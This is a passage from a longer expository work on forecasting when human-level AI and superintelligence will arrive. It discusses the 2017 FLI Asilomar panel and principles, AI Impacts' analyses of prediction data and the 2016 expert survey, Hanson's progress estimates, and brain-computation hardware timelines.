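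The afternoon panel, "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", got much more attention. Tegmark chaired it, and the nine panellists were Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, Tallinn, Kurzweil, Selman, Russell, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. They were to assume that somebody had built human-level AI. According to Pepping (2017), in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE*, the first three minutes were quick questions, which the panellists could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". They then discussed timescale, ways to slow AI down, risks and benefits.

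#### Whether superintelligence would happen

All nine thought superintelligence was possible. Tegmark then asked whether it would happen. The Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports that everyone said yes except Musk, who was joking, and Bostrom, who said "probably". Harris added that only a catastrophe or other world-changing event would prevent it.

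The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) later changed the question to whether superintelligence was "likely" and reported that all nine panelists said yes. It omitted the "probably" in the answer from Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on superintelligence and had been the most cautious person on the stage.

#### How long after human-level AI

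The panel disagreed about how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Musk thought that once an AI matched the smartest and most inventive human, it might be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity together. Several others expected the step to take years. Selman doubted that there would be a single step, because he expected AI to pass human level in some areas well before others, which he called "an uneven process". If he is right, there is no single moment from which to measure either estimate.

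Musk's estimate was far from what most experts believed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 also thought such rapid progress was possible but improbable.

These were all estimates of how long takeoff would last, not when superintelligence would arrive. The Big Think article confused the two. It described the arrival of superintelligence as "just a matter of when" and said the predictions "ranged from days to years", which implied that some panelists expected superintelligence within days.

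Two of the panellists discussed AGI's arrival, though neither gave a date in the remarks that Big Think quoted. Kurzweil said that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, as happened with chess and Go. He expected people to argue over AGI in the same way, and thought that by the time they agreed it had arrived, it would have existed for a few years. If so, even a perfect forecaster could not name a year that everyone would accept. Harris objected that people who take comfort in hearing that AI is 50 or 100 years away are assuming they know how long it will take to build it safely. Muehlhauser had made much the same argument in 2014.

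Chalmers called the event "very male and very crowded" on his web page of *conversations, debates, and panels*, and wrote that, despite the cast, "it didn't really work".

### What a poll of guests can measure

Agreement among nine famous panellists, or the median of an attendee poll, is weaker evidence than an expert survey, mainly because of how the participants were selected. AI Impacts looked at surveys from earlier conferences on artificial general intelligence and concluded that the participants knew a lot about AI but were probably too optimistic, partly because enthusiasts are more likely to attend. FLI's guests were more varied, and some were public sceptics. But the people who chose them thought the subject important, and anyone who thought it silly could decline to attend.

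The superintelligence panelists were chosen from an already selected group. In Etzioni's survey the year before, a quarter of the AAAI Fellows who replied said that superintelligence would never arrive. If Tegmark had picked nine of those Fellows at random, the chance of getting nobody who said "never" would have been 0.75⁹, or about 8%. The choice of guests is therefore a better explanation for the panel's agreement than luck, though luck is possible. Etzioni had been on the morning panel.

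A larger sample would not have made these polls representative. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reported on the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that Tegmark ran to accompany *Life 3.0*. That is more than eighty times the number of people at Asilomar, but the respondents were self-selected. In 2026, a reader raised a similar problem in a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a poll from an invitation-only summit. The reader complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The reader guessed that the cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field.

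The answers also depend on how the questions were worded. Someone might agree that an outcome is possible but not that it is likely or will happen. "Human-level AI" is also ambiguous. In his online survey, Tegmark asked when AI would outperform humans at all *intellectual* tasks, which a machine could do without being able to do physical tasks such as changing a bed. Someone who answered a question about human-level AI at Puerto Rico may have included physical tasks.

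#### Social pressure

People also answer differently when others are watching, and AI researchers had for years been under pressure not to discuss AI safety. Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes a talk about "breaking the taboo". The speaker told of a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret from his professor, then learned that the professor was doing the same. Such a researcher would probably not have raised a hand for an early date at an ordinary AI conference.

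At FLI's conferences, the pressure was instead toward expressing concern about AI. The audience at Puerto Rico laughed loudly when Russell mentioned the idea that only Luddites who knew little about AI were worried about it. At Asilomar, Alexander heard applause for the call to break the taboo, followed by talk of the lucrative grants people had received. Some of the grantmakers were in the room. This does not mean that anyone lied, and it is hard to say how much the pressure affected the dates attendees predicted, since a researcher could worry about AI and still expect it late.

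A survey by the writer Martin Ford is better evidence that AI researchers dislike giving dates in public. In 2018, for a Packt book, he asked 23 leading figures in AI to guess when human-level AI would arrive. Five declined, and most of the other 18 wanted their guesses to stay anonymous. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who both let Ford name them, gave the earliest and latest guesses, 2029 and 2200. Anyone who saw only the guesses people made under their own names would have thought the field more polarised than it was.

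A secret ballot would have given FLI better data on dates, but a show of hands is much better at changing what people believe about each other. A guest who wanted to know whether it was safe to admit to an interest in superintelligence needed to see who else had a hand up. Alexander thought the conference had done a great job of creating "common knowledge" that everyone valued research on AI's goals, whether or not everyone really did. Common knowledge means that each person knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

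### The capability caution principle

FLI also used Asilomar to draw up 23 principles for AI, and it published more about this process than about its poll on dates. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected opinions from existing reports, looked for overlaps and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list. Small groups then discussed it at Asilomar, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. Finally, the organisers asked all the guests which versions they supported and kept only principles with at least 90% support.

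ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) lists "Capability Caution" as principle 19, the first under "Longer-Term Issues". The principle is to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on future AI capabilities, because experts disagree.

A principle with a date in it would almost certainly have failed, because guests who expected human-level AI in twenty years and guests who expected it in two hundred could not both have supported it. Both groups could support this principle because their disagreement was the reason for it. Only people who were confident that AI would stop short of some level had to object. The principle is also one-sided. It applies only to the assumption that AI will never reach human level, so someone who is certain that it will do so by 2030 can still sign.

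Conn (2017) interviewed some of the signatories for *How Smart Can AI Get?* and found that they agreed for different reasons. Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought it better to play safe, given how badly people a hundred years ago would have predicted the present. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew a comparison with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case. Guruduth Banavar of IBM, by contrast, did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become. His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit on what people and machines could do together, which is a different subject from machines replacing people.

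Conn's explanation went further than the text. She wrote that until there was concrete evidence of what AI could achieve, it was safer to assume that it had no upper limits. Most researchers would accept declining to assume a limit as ordinary scientific caution, but assuming there is none is a planning rule that commits people to spending time and money on very capable AI.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that he of course agreed with the principle because, as a scientist, he was against unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he thought this distracted people from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, also believe that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent, and they object to FLI producing them at an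 invitation-only meeting where people who built AI could set the terms of the public debate.

The wording of the capability caution principle contains no forecast, so Weld and these critics are reading one into it. But Weld was right that agreeing to the principle would not settle what to work on. FLI said that Andrew Ng, then head of AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, cared about AI safety but put short-term problems first because he expected advanced AI later. Ng could accept capability caution without changing his priorities, and anyone who wanted him to change them would have had to argue with him about when advanced AI would arrive.

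Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them over lunch. At his table, a Harvard professor calmly led everyone to an answer, but Alexander's girlfriend told him that people at other tables nearly came to blows.

### Beneficial AGI, 2019

FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference on AGI. It surveyed the participants again, but the programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) mentions no poll on when AGI would arrive. The survey was about long-term goals, and the organisers built panels around the questions that caused the most disagreement, including whether to build superintelligence at all, who or what should control it, and whether AGI should be conscious.

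Forecasting received less attention. At the workshop before the conference, a panel discussed which elements of a scenario were most likely. At the conference, Bengio spoke about the challenges on the way to AGI, then debated possible paths with Bostrom and two others. On the last morning, everyone voted electronically to rank next steps.

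## What AI Impacts learned from surveys and past predictions

AI Impacts published far more about its evidence on timelines than FLI did about its polls. According to AI Impacts, Grace and Christiano founded the project in 2014 and ran it from MIRI in Berkeley. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *How well can we actually predict the future?*, Grace said it still had only about two full-time people.

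AI Impacts considered public discussion of advanced AI "highly fragmented and of limited credibility", and wanted to give researchers, funders and policymakers something more reliable. Its staff built a website of short pages instead of writing one long report. Each page covered a single question or body of evidence, and they meant to keep revising the pages in response to disagreements. To choose topics, they began with a large question, such as when human-level AI would arrive, and listed the kinds of evidence that could bear on it, such as expert opinion and hardware trends. They kept dividing these into narrower topics until each was small enough for one person to investigate. In 2018, for example, a colleague of Grace's was investigating how smart pigeons are.

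Short pages let outsiders check one claim at a time, but errors can remain if nobody checks. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of all the surveys the staff knew of, has the same wrong dates for Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers as the notes for the online discussion of Bostrom's book.

### The prediction database

MIRI had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 of them in *How We’re Predicting AI* and found that the most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from old predictions that had already failed.

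AI Impacts cleaned up the collection, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists the changes. The staff removed duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and survey medians that the database listed as one person's view. They also added some missing predictions.

AI Impacts then had to turn loose statements into dates. Someone who says AI will arrive in about 2045 probably thinks it is as likely as not by then, while someone who says it will not exist by 2080 has ruled out the earlier years without saying when it will come. The group therefore recorded up to two dates for each person: the latest year by which the statement implied AI was less likely than not, and the earliest year by which it implied AI was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, a few years later than the 2030 that Armstrong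 and Sotala's method gave.

While working with the data, Grace found that no column showed who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the conclusion about experts to a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. One label in that column, "expert authority", apparently meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment. Armstrong and Sotala had read the label as identifying the experts, so they counted Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others as experts for some of their predictions and as non-experts for others. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

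### Whether forecasters always say "about 20 years"

Armstrong then redid the comparison for Grace's post, using four groups. Two of the groups were AGI researchers, who work directly on building general intelligence, and other AI researchers, who work on narrower problems.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
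| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Just over a third of the predictions fell in the 10-to-25-year range, so "about 20 years" was a common answer but far from universal. It was most common among AGI researchers and futurists, but the numbers are very small. Seven of the 13 AGI researchers in the database (54%) made predictions in that range.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares predictions made before and after 2000 and reports that the predicted waits for AI had a similar spread in both sets. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, all giving a wait shorter than the whole database's median of 30 years. The probability that six predictions picked at random would all fall below the median is (½)⁶, or 1.6%.

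Those six, however, came from people who had chosen to make a public prediction. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed more than 60 computer scientists who worked in or near AI, and their median estimate for human-level AI was 50 years away. Fewer than a third expected it within 20 years. Michie seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the median is rough. Still, the survey suggests that Simon and Minsky, whose failed predictions Bostrom quoted, were more optimistic than many of their colleagues.

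AI Impacts also found a flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions. If forecasters in 1995 had divided evenly between predicting AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, the 10-year and 20-year predictions would have failed by 2016, but nobody could yet say whether the 30-year ones were wrong. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short ones, however good the forecasters were. If they still resemble the full set of predictions, recent forecasters must be making fewer long predictions than earlier ones did. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found is therefore a sign that old and new predictions differ, although directly comparing predictions from before and after 2000 showed little difference.

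People who say decade after decade that human-level AI is the same number of years away may be ignoring what has happened in the meantime, and AI Impacts counted this as some evidence against their accuracy. But a sensible forecaster could do the same. Someone who thinks each year brings a 2% chance of human-level AI will put the 50% date about 34 years away, because 0.98³⁴ is about 0.5. If 20 years pass without it and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 50% date will still be about 34 years away.

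### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

Like the guests at AGI conferences, AGI researchers may have predicted earlier dates because they knew more, or because the enthusiasm that drew them to the subject made them optimistic. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Even if everyone's guesses were right on average, people who happened to guess too early would be more likely to enter the field, which would make the field's median too early. The database can't show which explanation is right. Part of the gap may not be real, because AI Impacts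 had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions in earlier years.

People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey, by roughly a decade when AI Impacts compared similar groups. This may be because people with surprising views are keener to announce them. The true difference could be larger, since someone who publicly says AI will exist by 2060 may expect it in 2035, but the database records 2060.

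There was practically no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and how long they predicted AI would take to arrive. The data therefore did not support another common suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive in time for them to benefit from it, since older people would then predict shorter waits.

Public predictions also came from a narrow set of people. Open Philanthropy reviewed a collection of individual forecasts in 2016 and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

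### The 2016 survey

Many earlier surveys had a similar problem because they recruited people at AGI conferences or through enthusiasts. Grace and colleagues chose a precisely defined population for their own survey: all researchers with a paper at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the most prestigious in machine learning. They wrote to 1,634 authors in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) replied.

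The researchers did not mention the survey's subject in the invitation, offered payment and kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, so as not to attract only people with strong views. They later looked up the careers of respondents and of 399 non-respondents, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. This is a much better check than Müller and Bostrom's, which relied on three late replies, though non-respondents could still have held different opinions about AI.

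Grace also tested draft questions in person. She told Wiblin and Harris that after each answer, the interviewers asked what the person thought the question meant. Some people had completely misunderstood, for instance by not noticing that a question was about superintelligence rather than human-level AI. Grace suspected that respondents to earlier surveys had made the same mistakes without anyone finding out.

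#### From individual answers to one date

The main question was about HLMI in Grace and colleagues' strict sense, which covers every task. They calculated the group's forecast in four steps:

1. Each respondent supplied three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. This gave a probability for every year.
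3. For each year, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that HLMI exists by year *t*, the group's probability is *F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *Fᵢ*(*t*).
4. They read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

The result was 45 years, or 2061. The average reached 10% after only nine years, in 2025.

A gamma curve can match any two of a person's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested the method on a later round of the survey and found that the choice of curve made little difference to the group result, while the choice of average mattered more. If three people give 1%, 5% and 60% chances of HLMI by some year, their mean is 22% but their median is 5%. When the mean is used, a few people who are confident that AI is close can therefore raise the early part of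 the group's curve.

This matters most for the 10% date. The averaged curves put it at 2025. Respondents asked for a 10% date gave a median of 15 years, or 2031. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 1% for ten years ahead and 10% for twenty, which puts the 10% date at 2036. All three dates come from the same survey and use the same definition of HLMI.

### How the wording changed the answer

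Grace and colleagues deliberately asked about the same development in several ways. They randomly assigned respondents either to name the years that matched given probabilities, or to name the probabilities that matched given years. Most respondents answered about every *task* (HLMI). Others answered about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to all four versions:

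| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 3% |

The gaps in the last two rows are due to a typing error, which changed 50 years to 40 in one version.

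#### Years or probabilities

Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%, although a consistent answer would have been about 50%. The same inconsistency appeared in most of the other questions, and among members of the public whom AI Impacts had recruited online for a trial.

The difference was larger for more distant events. Both groups of respondents put a 50% chance of automating truck driving ten years away. For surgeons' work, respondents who named years put a 50% chance 30 years away, while those who named probabilities did not reach 50% until 50 years. For AI researchers' work, those who named years put a 50% chance 50 years away, while those who named probabilities gave a 10% chance for the same period.

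Grace was not sure why, but suggested to Wiblin and Harris that people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. People asked to estimate the chance of HLMI for several different years can give low numbers for all of them. When they are asked for the year with a 50% chance instead, they can't do this, so they choose a date that feels far off, such as 40 or 50 years away.

#### Tasks or occupations

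The change from tasks to occupations had a much larger effect. Among respondents who named years, the median 50% date was 40 years away for tasks and 90 years away for occupations. Among those who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years fell from 10% to 0.01%, which Grace (2017) described in *Some survey results!* as a factor of a thousand. When Grace and colleagues combined the year and probability versions using their fitted curves, they got a 50% chance of HLMI in 45 years (2061) and of full automation in 122 years (2138), a difference of 77 years.

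The order is also wrong. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The probability that machines can do all occupations should therefore be at least as high, at any date, as the probability that they can do all tasks.

Respondents to the occupation question first gave dates for truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated when all occupations would be automatable. Among those who answered in years, the median was 100 years for the occupation they had named, but 90 years for all occupations. Full automation can't come before the automation of any single occupation, so at least some respondents seem to have contradicted themselves.

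Grace offered two explanations. People may take "task" to mean something that takes five minutes, but associate "surgeon" with many hours of work that somebody has to plan and coordinate. Others may take "human level" to mean the level of a person with no special skills, even though the question ruled this out. An AI researcher the team interviewed beforehand had suggested the second explanation and correctly predicted that a question about occupations would get a very different answer.

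Earlier surveys had mostly asked people to name years, and had asked about human-level AI in general instead of particular jobs. Grace noted that this version of the question produces the earliest dates of the four. Müller and Bostrom's results might have been decades later with different wording. Even with this version, the 2016 respondents gave a 50% date around 2057, later than the 2035 to 2050 of previous surveys. Grace attributed the later date partly to the stricter definition of HLMI.

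#### Asia and North America

Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years. The Asian and North American groups' forecasts of when AI could do a job differed by less than half a year for truck drivers and by about ten years for surgeons.

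Greater expertise probably doesn't explain the 44-year gap. All the respondents had published at the same two conferences, many of the Asian respondents worked outside Asia, and neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a respondent gave. Whatever caused the gap affected beliefs about distant events far more than near ones.

### Why Grace called the answers weak evidence

Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had roughly the same beliefs on average. The 77-year difference must therefore be mostly due to the questions. The most likely explanation is that few respondents had a settled opinion about the date, and most made one up on the spot, influenced by the wording. Adamczewski mentions a stricter interpretation, that expert opinion on the date is "undefined or unstable" and there is nothing to measure. He still preferred to combine the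 versions, because readers will otherwise choose the one they like. In the later round, the dates for tasks and occupations were still 69 years apart, and six of seven papers that quoted dates from it gave only the earlier one.

Researchers often average unreliable guesses. Grace observed that individual guesses at the number of jellybeans in a jar are poor, but the average can be good. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't help when the wording of a question pushes everyone in the same direction. Because nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate answer, Grace and colleagues averaged the year and probability versions of the question.

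A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh seemed to support their result. He asked other specialists a nearly identical question about HLMI, and the median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. This suggests that machine learning researchers' forecasts were not unusual, but any error caused by the wording would have affected both surveys.

Grace told Wiblin and Harris that the survey answers were "a small amount of evidence" and that nobody should take them as their main estimate. She thought respondents had probably barely considered the questions, given how little time they spent on each. More than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although some were nearly certain it would arrive within 15 years and others gave it almost no chance within a century.

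She thought the answers had some value. If AI were only a few years away, researchers would probably notice, so a median of several decades was some evidence against a very early date. It was much less useful for choosing between 30 years and 100. In their paper, Grace and colleagues also gave a reason for hope, which was that long-run progress in many technologies has been regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and experts might be able to use such trends.

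The survey was more informative about respondents' priorities, which they could report without foresight. Asked how much society should prioritise research on reducing AI's risks, 48% of respondents said more than it did at the time, and only 12% said less. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. About two-thirds thought Russell's argument for why advanced AI could be dangerous pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only about a third thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI.

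### Hanson's question about past progress

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, wanted to use experts' knowledge without asking them to predict anything. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he proposed asking people with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They would judge the subfield as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't choose areas that had turned out well.

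Hanson's own answer for his part of AI was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at conferences and talks the same question. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects their replies. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robots that grasp objects. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level twenty years before.

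If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *n* years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is

*n*/*f* − *n*

This is 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years for Mitchell's subfield, 180 years for Shanahan's, and 80 years for Cardie's. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that it was still too early to build a research field around AI risk.

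AI Impacts saw real advantages in this method. Researchers know more about their subfield's past than about AI's future, and they have less reason to be optimistic about work that is already finished. Grace and colleagues therefore included a similar question in the 2016 survey, but without requiring twenty years of experience. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers, counting from 2020:

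| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Much of the difference between 372 and 36 years seems to come from how long respondents had worked in their fields. If someone joined a subfield four years ago and thinks it has since covered 10% of the distance, their estimate implies another 36 years. Someone who has watched the same subfield for twenty years may remember sixteen earlier years of little progress, and so give a longer estimate. The newcomer's estimate is better if the recent pace continues, but not if it was a temporary burst. The survey also included only machine learning researchers, whereas Hanson had asked people in older parts of AI.

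The method's main flaw is that it assumes progress happens at a constant speed. Suppose a program's ability doubles every five years and has just reached 5% of human level. Twenty years ago it was at 0.3%, so an expert would report that it had covered about 5% of the distance in that time. Hanson's formula gives another 380 years to reach human level, but at the same rate of doubling it would take only 22. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield had been faster in the second half of their time there.

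Computing costs show how much the assumption matters. According to the 2016 questionnaire, the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, or 400 over twenty. If a subfield needed that 400-fold drop to cover 5% of the distance, and needs the same drop again for each further 5%, the remaining 95% requires costs to fall by a factor of 400¹⁹, or about 10⁴⁹. Rerunning the evolution of intelligence in a year would take only about 10²⁸ times the power of the fastest supercomputer of 2013, even at the top of Bostrom's range. It is hard to believe that matching people at language or analogy needs so much more computing power than rerunning evolution.

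This argument fails if progress depends on ideas that more computing power can't supply, in which case Hanson's slow rate could continue. The 2016 respondents thought hardware had mattered a great deal. Their median guess was that AI would have made half as much progress if the cost of hardware had fallen only fivefold over the previous decade instead of twentyfold. They expected 30% less progress if there had been half as much research effort.

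## Estimates from brain-sized computing power and historical trends

Respondents to the 2016 survey thought cheaper hardware had driven much of AI's progress. If they were right, a forecaster can estimate when computers will match the human brain's computing power instead of relying on opinions. Moravec and Kurzweil had both predicted AI this way, and Grace (2015) redid the calculation with then-current computer prices.

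Grace considered two extremes. If the brain uses simple methods, people might build human-level AI soon after they could afford a brain's worth of computing power, by trying out a few brain-like programs. If it relies on sophisticated methods that nobody has discovered, even vast amounts of hardware might not make up for the missing ideas. She thought most possibilities lay in between, which made human-level AI unusually likely, though far from certain, to arrive around the same time as brain-sized hardware.

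### From a brain to a year

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations the brain performs. The usual unit is FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which counts simple arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications.
2. Find the price of that much computing. Grace put the cost of one FLOPS for one hour at about $10⁻¹³.
3. Choose the price at which the machine could compete with a person. Grace used $100 an hour.
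4. Extend the price trend until the cost falls to that level. Grace assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years.

If the brain performs *B* FLOPS, the hardware cost *B* × 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour in 2015, and the wait from 2015 is

4 × log₁₀(*B* × 10⁻¹³ ÷ 100) = 4 × (log₁₀ *B* − 15) years

Grace applied this to estimates by Moravec and Kurzweil, and to three from Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. The roadmap's three estimates differ in how much of the brain a computer would have to copy.

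| Brain estimate | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: neurons' spikes | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: electrical detail within neurons | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: neurons' chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

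The last two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, but their dates are only 12 years apart because prices fall a thousandfold in that time at Grace's rate. A very rough estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore still give a usable date. But the published estimates vary more widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a range from 10¹² to 10²⁸, which spreads the dates over 64 years at the same rate.

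The estimated date also depends on how cheap the hardware must be before someone builds the AI. Moravec expected suitable computers in the 2020s, over a decade later than the date Grace derived from his figures, because he thought a machine brain would make economic sense only when it cost about $1,000. He argued that nobody would waste a supercomputer on work that any human could do. Grace expected someone to build the AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million. She pointed out that a $1,000 machine brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times as much.

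### Counting messages instead of calculations

AI Impacts also tried measuring communication instead of calculation. Large computers often spend more time moving information than calculating with it, and much of the brain's energy and material goes to sending signals. Signals are also easier to count than calculations, because nobody knows in detail how neurons represent what they are computing.

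The measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS). A standard test gives a computer a large network of points joined by lines, or edges, and times how fast it can search the network by following them. A brain can't take the test, but its neurons already form a network, and each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, is roughly like following one edge. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives the calculation:

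(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 signals per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) compared the brain with Sequoia, the supercomputer that held the TEPS record at 2.3 × 10¹³. The brain was between about one and thirty times as powerful. A billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the cost would reach $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028.

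The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons and assumes that a signal carries about as much information as one step in the computer's search. It uses the average firing rate of neurons in place of the rate at synapses, which nobody had managed to measure. Points in the test's network have 32 links on average, while neurons have several thousand. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little but had not checked.

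Among eight supercomputers, performance in TEPS rose roughly in proportion to performance in FLOPS. If the same ratio holds for brains, the TEPS estimate is equivalent to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, a little above Kurzweil's figure. This agreement gives both estimates some support because the two methods start from different facts about the brain.

### A slower price trend

The evidence for the assumption about prices was weaker than it looked. One source for the four-year figure was a Wikipedia list in which the price of a billion FLOPS fell by 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the list has very little data from before 1997. The list's 2015 price was also less than a tenth of the prices AI Impacts had found itself, and its staff could not confirm it after trying for about half an hour.

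In 2017 AI Impacts looked at recent prices for graphics processors, the cheapest source of computing power. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports that prices were falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. A second dataset, from a benchmarking company, gave 12 years. According to Epoch AI's later *Trends in GPU price performance*, estimates for a tenfold improvement still ranged from about 6 to 15 years.

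If the price of computing takes 12 years to fall by a factor of ten, the 10¹⁸ estimate in Grace's table gives 2051 instead of 2027, and the 10²⁵ estimate gives 2135 instead of 2055. Slower price declines also widen the forecast for anyone unsure about the brain, because an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate moves the date by 36 years instead of 12.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) combines the uncertainties. Let *H* be the FLOPS per dollar at which hardware matches a brain for the price of a $100-an-hour worker, *C* the FLOPS per dollar available in 2017, and *R* the factor by which *C* grows each year. The wait is then

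*T* = log_R(*H*/*C*)

AI Impacts used the TEPS estimate for the brain and assumed that hardware lasts three years, which gave an *H* of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰. For *C* it used 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹, and for *R* 1.16 to 1.78. The result ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The 41-year figure is based on the slowest growth rate, 16% a year. With the same *H* and *C*, the fastest rate, 78% a year, gives about 11 years.

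AI Impacts reran the calculation with full probability distributions and a wider set of estimates of the brain's computing power. It gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

### Why brain-sized hardware gives no date for AI

The 30% chance that the hardware already existed was also a reason to doubt the approach. If hardware were nearly all that mattered, human-level AI might already have appeared by 2017. AI Impacts took its absence as some evidence that software mattered too, but still considered an early arrival more likely because of the calculation.

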